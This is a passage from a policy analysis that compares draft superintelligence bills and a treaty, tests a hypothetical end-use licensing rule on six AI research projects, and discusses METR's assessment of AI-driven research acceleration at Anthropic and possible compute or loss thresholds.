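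Their main trigger is computing power. They suggest banning any training run above 10^24 operations and requiring approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24. Smaller runs would need neither. The figures are examples, but far stricter than the American pause. DeepSeek's V3 used about three times the suggested maximum. The Hangzhou company's 2,000 H100 chips would exceed the limit in about 15 days.

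Scher and colleagues hope to preserve most of the current benefits of AI by letting people keep using existing models. But inspectors would have to check that data centres were running those models and not training new ones. The coalition would therefore prohibit anyone from keeping more computing power than 16 H100s provide (about $500,000 worth of chips) outside monitored facilities.

At the efficiency assumed earlier for the Hangzhou company, 16 H100s would take about 18 days to perform 10^22 operations and about five years to perform 10^24. Someone with a small private cluster could therefore break the approval rule fairly quickly but would struggle to carry out a banned training run in secret. Neither violation requires proof of what the owner meant to build.

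### Restricted research and who defines it

Compute limits alone would not be enough, because researchers keep finding ways to train better models with the same number of operations. Scher and colleagues therefore also restrict research that advances AI towards superintelligence, including work on better training algorithms, and research that would make the agreement harder to verify. The second category would presumably include a method for training a large model on thousands of scattered home computers, since inspectors would be looking for concentrations of chips.

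The agreement would cover much of the dual-purpose research that a catch-all is meant to leave alone. It would probably restrict work on a cheaper way to train a customer-service chatbot, even if the team's purpose was purely commercial. The drafters want to keep the restrictions "as narrow as possible" and include exceptions for safe, narrow applications such as self-driving cars. But a self-driving system may need better training methods, and an exception for the application does not settle whether engineers may invent them.

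Inspectors would check that training runs needing approval used only accepted methods, for example those on a published list. A new algorithm would be evidence that someone had done restricted research. This reverses the usual presumption of a catch-all control, because a developer could use a new method in a medium-sized run only after officials had accepted it.

An Executive Council, made up at first of the United States and China, would govern the agreement, and a technical body would coordinate the research restrictions and inspections. Scher and colleagues want few countries to have a say in changes so that the rules can adapt quickly, which would matter because new methods appear constantly. But the two governments with the largest AI industries would then decide what research is allowed everywhere else, and they might be tempted to protect their own companies.

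Those officials would also have to decide how precisely to describe the restricted research, as drafters of any list-based control must. A vague description would leave scientists unsure what they were allowed to do, while a precise one would need frequent revision and, if public, might point people towards the most promising methods.

The drafters think enforcement is feasible partly because few people, perhaps thousands or tens of thousands, can do this research. Governments would interview researchers, protect whistleblowers and use their intelligence services. These methods would at least produce information about what a team was trying to do, which is harder to learn by counting chips. But under the agreement, that information would serve to establish whether the research was restricted, and restricted work would be unlawful even if the team showed that it had an ordinary purpose.

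The agreement would be a treaty between governments, so it would rely largely on national laws to punish individual scientists, and those laws could differ on what a scientist must have known or intended. In the United States, restrictions on discussing or publishing research would also raise the free-speech problems described earlier. Scher and colleagues acknowledged that the political will for their agreement did not exist in 2025. They thought its limits would have been technically sufficient then, but warned that more capable AI or new methods would weaken them.

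### How far each draft depends on end use

| Draft | Main triggers | State of mind | Research with ordinary uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| American bill | Superhuman or disempowering abilities, a listed trait, or 10^25 training operations | Recklessness is enough for criminal penalties | Banned if the system has a listed trait |
| British bill | Work designed to build superintelligence, improve a listed skill or automate AI research | Intent, or failing to act as a reasonable expert would | No general exemption, and no defence that the work was an adjunct to other research |
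| Draft agreement | 10^24 training operations, unmonitored chips or restricted research | Largely a matter for national law | Exceptions for safe, narrow applications |

The British bill relies most on purpose, because it covers work "designed" to produce superintelligence. But a prosecutor would often find it easier to prove that a company meant to improve a listed skill or automate its research. The American bill depends mostly on what a system can do, with a compute threshold for the pause. The draft agreement depends mostly on computing power and the subject of the research.

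The drafters had reason to avoid a pure end-use test, because they saw a company that reaches superintelligence while trying to improve a chatbot as just as much of a threat as one that set out to build it. A rule limited to people who know they are working towards superintelligence could miss the chatbot company until very late. The weapons rules have less of this problem, since a company is unlikely to build a nuclear bomb while trying to improve a reactor.

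But the drafters lost much of the appeal of a catch-all, because they had to name skills, methods and numbers, and the restrictions apply to people with no interest in superintelligence. They also made less use of licences than export controls do. Under the draft agreement, a developer could seek approval for a medium-sized training run, and under the American bill, a company could eventually apply for a charter. The British bill has no procedure for licensing a project that would otherwise be an offence, so a laboratory with a useful project of doubtful legality would have to abandon it or risk prosecution.

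## A superintelligence end-use rule tested on six research projects

All three drafts rely heavily on abilities, computing power or kinds of research, so they give little idea of how a rule based on purpose would work. The rule below follows the pattern of the EAR's weapons catch-alls. It is an illustration that no government or campaign group has proposed.

> 1. No one may perform, fund or transfer AI research without a licence if they know the research will be used to develop superintelligence.
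> 2. "Superintelligence" means AI that greatly outperforms humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. "Develop" includes research and design, whether or not the work succeeds.
> 3. "Know" includes being aware of a high probability, which a court may infer from conscious disregard or wilful avoidance of facts.
> 4. The licensing agency may inform anyone that specified research needs a licence because it could be used to develop superintelligence.

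Most of this wording has a close equivalent in the EAR. The main change is the word "perform", which extends the rule to a team in California that sends nothing to anyone.

### How specific the knowledge must be

The phrase "knowing that it will be used" can be read in two ways. On a narrow reading, researchers need a licence only if they know that a particular project to develop superintelligence will use their work. On a broad reading, they need one if they know that their work will contribute something to superintelligence, whoever builds it. Under clause 3, awareness of a high probability counts as knowledge on both readings. Law firms split in a similar way over the 2025 statement on AI training.

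A drafter could accidentally settle the question in favor of the broad reading by copying the wording of the EAR's US-person control into the superintelligence rule. In the text published by BIS, that control covers any contract, service or employment "you know may assist or benefit" a listed end use, so an American only has to know that the work might help. An earlier version applied to Americans who "directly assist" a prohibited activity, and Learn Export Compliance's *Update on Restrictions on U.S. Persons Activities Under the Biden Administration* describes the current word, "support", as a looser standard. With the phrase "may assist or benefit", the superintelligence rule would cover even more than the broad reading suggests.

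Under clause 4, a researcher who receives a notice needs a licence whatever she knew before.

### The six projects

Suppose a software company finds a way to train a model to work on one programming job for two days without losing track, and wants to use the method to improve the coding assistant it sells. On the narrow reading, the company can go ahead unless it has its own superintelligence project or passes the method to a laboratory that it knows has one.

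On the broad reading, it almost certainly needs a licence, because AI researchers spend much of their time writing code. Anthropic regularly tests how much new models can speed up the code that trains AI models. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic says Claude now writes more than 80% of its merged code*, Claude Opus 4 made this code run about three times as fast as the original in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it run about 52 times as fast as the original in April 2026. A company that had read those figures would struggle to deny knowing that better coding models help people build more powerful AI.

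Existing export lists would probably not control the coding method. They control technology only if it is "required" to reach the performance of a controlled item, and they generally control software only if it was "specially designed or modified" for that item. Kolja Brockmann of SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, finds that basic machine-learning algorithms would usually fail the "required" test, even if the finished model were controlled, because they have so many other uses. The coding method is less basic but would probably fail too, because a laboratory could likely train its models another way. Adding the word "required" to the rule would therefore exempt most general research and much of the research that superintelligence is likely to depend on.

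The next project is a cheaper technique for inference (running a finished model). Suppose a start-up halves the cost of each answer and sells the technique to 40 cloud companies. A hospital could then run a chatbot for less money, and a laboratory with a fixed number of chips could run twice as many AI research agents. The narrow reading affects only sales to customers that the start-up knows are serving a superintelligence project. The broad reading affects every sale, because at least one such laboratory is very likely to use a technique that halves its costs.

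The interpretability tool, which helps researchers understand what happens inside a model, is a harder case. Suppose a non-profit builds a tool to detect whether a model is deceiving its users, and gives it to a laboratory that openly says it is developing superintelligence. The laboratory uses the tool to check its newest model, and also discovers why a training run had stalled.

The non-profit would need a licence even on the narrow reading, because checking a model is part of developing it. Safety researchers who work closely with a laboratory often know more about its plans than an ordinary supplier does. A knowledge test could therefore burden them more than it burdens a distant supplier whose product speeds up the laboratory's work.

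The easiest case is a protein-design model that a drug company trains on protein sequences to suggest new enzymes. Neither reading of the rule requires a licence for it. The biological weapons catch-all would still apply if the company knew that a weapons programme would use the model. If the team discovered a better training method that also worked on language models, that method might need a licence on the broad reading, so the rule would have to apply to individual results as well as whole projects.

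Suppose a leading laboratory builds an AI research agent, used only by its employees, that proposes changes to the laboratory's models, runs the experiments and writes up the results. If the company's plans describe superintelligence as the goal, the laboratory needs a licence on either reading. If the plans describe the next version of its commercial assistant, it needs one only on the broad reading, although the agent and the experiments are identical.

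Finally, a professor and two students work out how to train models on half as much data and post the paper online. The narrow reading does not restrict them, because they have no particular project in mind. On the broad reading, they need a licence before posting, because they can be fairly sure that the leading laboratories will use the result. An exemption like the American one for published research would remove that duty. Without it, they might break the law unknowingly. Brockmann warns that some researchers do not realise export controls apply to them.

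The table assumes no research exemption.

| Project | Knowledge of a specific prohibited project | High probability of any contribution | "Is informed" notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training method for long coding tasks | Free, unless the company or a known recipient has such a project | Licence | Licence if named, but officials may not know the method exists |
| Cheaper inference technique | Free, except for sales to a known project | Licence | Licence if named, but one notice would not stop similar techniques elsewhere |
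| Interpretability tool | Licence if supplied to a known project | Probably a licence | Licence if named, though officials would have little reason to restrict it |
| Protein-design model | Free | Free | Licence if named, though officials could hardly justify it |
| In-house AI research agent | Depends on the laboratory's stated plans | Licence | Licence if named, and probably the best use of a notice |
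| Openly published university result | Free | Licence before posting | Licence if named in time, but useless after publication |

### A calculation with invented figures

Suppose a country has 1,000 AI research projects. In 50, the researchers are trying to develop superintelligence. Another 600 involve general work that those 50 teams would probably use, such as better training methods and cheaper inference. The other 350 are narrow projects like the protein model. These figures are invented, and nobody knows the real ones.

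The broad reading requires licences for 50 + 600 = 650 projects, of which only 50, or 7.7 per cent, are attempts to develop superintelligence.

Even if officials approved all 600 general projects, the wait could slow them down. If each team had to stop work for 60 days, the delays would total 36,000 days, or almost 99 years of project time. A quicker process would shorten the delays but give officials less time to find the 50 projects they were looking for.

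The narrow reading covers at most the 50 teams and leaves the 600 free, except when someone knowingly passes results to a superintelligence project. That is much closer to what people want from an end-use rule, but the 50 could still read whatever the 600 published. If half of the 50 had kept their aims out of writing, and investigators had no other evidence, the rule might cover only 25.

The weapons rules mostly avoid this trade-off because a pump sold to a dairy does not help a weapons plant. Once a training method is published, however, every laboratory can use it.

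### When the developer is also the end user

Catch-all controls usually apply when an item passes from one party to another. The seller can look at the order, question the buyer and decide whether the answers make sense. With the in-house research agent, there is no order, and the people who know its purpose work for the company that wants to use it.

The EAR's definition of knowledge also does not specify when a company "knows" something, or whether every employee's knowledge counts as the company's, as Export Law Blog observes in discussing charges against Amplifier Research. BIS has warned exporters that one employee's knowledge can count, but in a research laboratory that could lead to strange results.

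Suppose the chief scientist has written a plan for superintelligence, while an engineer on another team is making the research agent's error messages easier to read. If the rule treats the chief scientist's knowledge as the whole company's, even the engineer's work may need a licence. But if only the chief scientist's own team is treated as knowing about the plan, the company could keep it within that team and have other employees build most of the system.

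Outsiders would find it hard to work out what the company knew. In August 2026 Anthropic told the public that AI had sped up its research considerably but had not yet doubled the pace. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that a private version put the central estimate just below a twofold speedup, with a note that the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR, the evaluator that read the private version, calculated that one leading indicator implied a speedup of 1.97 times. The two versions are consistent, but an official who had seen only the public one would have known much less about how close the company was to doubling its pace.

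A licence with conditions would deal with this better than investigating each employee's state of mind, because officials would not have to decide what the engineer knew about the error messages. The laboratory could get one licence for its whole research programme. In return, it would keep records of what its AI agents did, show those records to inspectors, and stop and report if its models began to improve faster than an agreed rate.

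METR's work at Anthropic gives some idea of what inspectors could learn. Its team, equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, worked there for eleven weeks until late October 2026. The team interviewed about fifteen staff and examined internal data on test scores, computing power, headcount and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

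The team produced the estimate Schlangen cited, that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. It would not have been surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times the earlier rate. It guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80 per cent of the current acceleration. A small team obtained this useful information in under three months.

However, METR depended on Anthropic's cooperation. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR's evaluators had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided computing power between making models more capable and making them safer. METR acknowledged that criticising redactions could affect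 its future access to companies. A licence could make both access and the check compulsory, so inspectors could criticise a company without risking future access.

Anthropic has said it will place evaluators from several outside organisations inside the company, with access comparable to that of its own risk assessors. That would make a licensing scheme easier to start, but a company can withdraw voluntary access.

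Licences with conditions would need inspectors who understand how developers train the most advanced models, and those developers want to hire the same people. One member of METR's team had turned down a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. Inspectors would also learn secrets that rivals and foreign governments want.

The larger drawback is that a licence for the whole programme would also give officials influence over a laboratory's ordinary research. They could limit the licence's conditions to the riskiest work, but would then have to decide which work that was. A company with twenty researchers might also struggle to afford the record-keeping and inspections, even if a large developer barely noticed them.

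### When the end use is a forecast

The drone factory already existed when the Ohio company shipped its oven, but nobody has built superintelligence, so a researcher applying the rule has to predict where her work will lead. Under the narrow reading, she only needs to know that a project is an attempt to build superintelligence. Even then, two people could disagree about whether a project to build "the next model" was such an attempt.

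The evidence for these predictions is poor. CSET's *When AI Builds AI* concludes that the existing evidence, including benchmark tests, is not enough to measure or forecast the automation of AI research. It warns that an "intelligence explosion", in which AI improves itself extremely quickly, may be hard to detect or rule out in advance.

METR's assessment has since provided better evidence, but experts can still draw very different conclusions from it. Ajeya Cotra (2026) argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, notes that most outside researchers have projected a much later date.

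Part of Cotra's argument is a calculation of how much AI must be speeding up Anthropic's researchers. It has several steps:

- Progress in AI depends on both training computation and better methods. If computation grows no faster than before, methods have to improve about two to three times as fast for overall progress to double.
- Finding better methods takes researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally in a simple economic model, labour has to speed up by the square of that figure, or about four to nine times.
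- Discoveries get harder as researchers use up the easier ones, which raises the required speed-up to perhaps ten times.

Staff at Anthropic have informally reported a speed-up of about twelve times, close to Cotra's answer. But Cotra calls the estimate very uncertain, and a different assumption at any step would change it. For example, if labour mattered more than computing power for experiments, a smaller speed-up would be enough.

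Suppose two engineers at the same company are working on the same training method. One accepts Cotra's argument and thinks the work will probably lead to superintelligence within a year or two. The other thinks progress will soon stall. On the broad reading, only the first engineer needs a licence, because the EAR's test depends on what each person is aware of. The rule would put the heaviest burden on people who take the risk most seriously and give them a reason to avoid reading about it.

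Compliance & Enforcement sums up the high-probability test as the question "What did you really think was happening?" It is sensible to ask this of a sales manager who ignored drawings of a nerve-agent line, because the drawings show what was happening. Asking the engineers amounts to asking for their opinion on an unsettled scientific question.

BIS has been relying more on this test. Carlson (2025), in *From Peanuts to Elephant-Sized Penalties*, writes that the bureau's settlement with Cadence in the 2025 sales case depended on what the company had "reason to know", including awareness of a high probability. Huneke said on a podcast co-hosted with Carlson that the standard "isn't scientific" and that companies should be ready to defend their checks, according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Could Soon Make More Use of High-Probability Knowledge Standard, Advisers Say* (2025). A company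 can defend its checks on a customer by showing what it asked and what the customer answered, but it is much less clear what a researcher should check before deciding that a new training method will not lead to superintelligence.

Officials could take over the forecasting by sending notices that name particular projects. They might tell a laboratory by letter that its research agent needs a licence from Monday. Everyone else could carry on, including the 600 general teams in the invented example. The two engineers would have the same duty whatever they believed. The word "could" in clause 4 comes from BIS's similar power over US persons.

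Officials would still have to make the forecast, and they may be no better at it than researchers. The word "could" sets a low standard that would let a cautious agency name almost any project, as critics of Commerce's letter to Anthropic might point out. Congress could require the agency to give its evidence, let researchers appeal, and make each notice expire after a few months. Those safeguards would make misuse harder but take staff and time.

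Notices also depend on officials learning of a project early enough. They might never hear of an in-house agent unless the law required laboratories to report such work. By the time a notice arrived, the laboratory might have finished the agent or used it to build something better.

Deciding whether to publish the notices would be difficult. A public list would help other researchers understand the rule but might point rivals towards promising methods. If the notices stayed secret, researchers elsewhere could spend months on similar work before learning that it needed a licence.

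### When the end use is a better version of a product

A drone factory falls under the missile rule once its drones can fly 300 kilometres. Ordinary AI products may lead to superintelligence without crossing a comparable threshold. For example, a developer improves its coding assistant, uses it to help build the next model, and sells that model as a better assistant.

This is already happening at Anthropic, which sells its Claude models and uses them to develop new ones. In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed ways to track how much AI contributes to its own development. The company estimated that Claude had led about 26 per cent of its AI research and development in August.

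The Chinese technology site IT之家, in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), reports that Claude leads 26 per cent of Anthropic's internal AI research and development, up from below 1 per cent in February. On Anthropic's scale, AI "leads" a task if it can do most of the work from a general instruction while people supervise. Claude at least collaborated on over 90 per cent of the work and did none of it with full autonomy.

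To produce the estimate, Anthropic collected about 15,000 tasks from its July work records and internal documents and grouped them into a hierarchy of 542 categories. Claude then investigated how staff did each kind of task, and a separate Claude model rated how much of the work AI did. This is a reasonable way to follow a trend inside one company, but it would have a weakness as evidence of whether the company needed a licence, because the company's own product gave the ratings.

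Even a laboratory with complete records could truthfully say that it was only improving a product. A narrow knowledge test would not cover its work, and licences or notices would help only if officials had a way to decide when the improvement had gone too far.

A compute threshold would set a clear limit. Officials could check compliance with it more easily than they could check a company's intentions, and it would not affect most small teams. American officials moved towards thresholds in the chip rules for similar reasons. A superintelligence rule could require a licence above the limit, whatever the developer's purpose, and apply the knowledge test below it.

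METR's evaluators were confident that faster growth in training computation had not caused Anthropic's acceleration, so officials watching only for unusually large training runs would have had little warning of it. A limit on computation might still slow the company down, but officials would have to keep changing the limit as methods improved.

AI companies have begun to discuss an alternative. In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that laboratories adopt common limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model compresses text after the first stage of training. Each laboratory would commit not to cross a limit until it had reached a milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. In principle, a loss limit could catch better training methods that a compute threshold would miss, because these methods can reduce loss without more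 computation.

Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied by publishing the company's own loss figures. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) calls loss an excellent research tool but lists three drawbacks to basing a limit on it. One is that loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, the second stage of training, in which models learn skills such as solving science problems and writing code. A developer could therefore make its research agent considerably better without changing its pretraining loss. Officials would need other tests as well, and developers would have to let them see the results.

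The drafter could instead choose a narrower end use, such as automated AI research. Clause 1 would then apply to people who know that their work will be used to build systems that do AI research with little human help. The in-house agent would clearly need a licence, and the protein model would not. The inference technique, the coding method and the university paper would generally not need one unless their developers knew that such a system would use them. The interpretability tool would not need a licence if people used it only to check finished models for deception.

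This end use also leaves better evidence. A laboratory's records show who chose an experiment, who ran it and who approved the results. According to Brockmann's analysis, training data is another clue, because developers often have to select and label it for a particular goal. A company that paid for records of thousands of AI experiments and their outcomes would find it hard to argue that it only wanted to improve a customer-service chatbot.

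That clue would not always be available. Brockmann cautions that developers design some data sets and models for a wide range of uses, and that governments could not control all transfers of them without seriously disrupting AI development and trade. Customs officers also cannot inspect software and data as they would physical goods, so investigators would need specialised audits and digital forensics.

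In the invented example, suppose that 40 of the 50 superintelligence teams and 80 of the 600 general teams are trying to automate AI research. The narrower rule would cover 120 projects, a third of which would be attempts to develop superintelligence, a far higher share than under the broad reading. But it would miss the ten superintelligence teams that relied mainly on human researchers, and it would still require 80 teams with other aims to get licences, some of which might be using AI to do safety research.

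The drafter would also have to define how much automation was too much. Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold for progress that AI has "dramatically accelerated". The company meets it if its models' capabilities improve twice as fast as in the fastest sustained period before AI contributed much, and AI's role in research could plausibly explain the difference. In its filing for a stock market listing, Anthropic wrote that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra thinks METR's assessment shows that Anthropic has already met it.

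METR's best estimate was that Anthropic's benchmark scores were improving at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Its estimate using models from all developers was 1.4. A legal limit of two would therefore fall within the range of reasonable estimates, and each side in a legal dispute could find an expert to support its case. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) also found it plausible that the company's July models had crossed an earlier warning threshold, but agreed that the risk of catastrophe from them was low.

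Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, writes that what counts as AI-driven self-improvement is an open question for regulators. Based on Anthropic's August figures, a rule that counted research in which AI collaborates would have covered over 90 per cent of the company's AI research and development. A rule that counted only research led by AI would have covered about 26 per cent, and one limited to fully autonomous research would have covered none.
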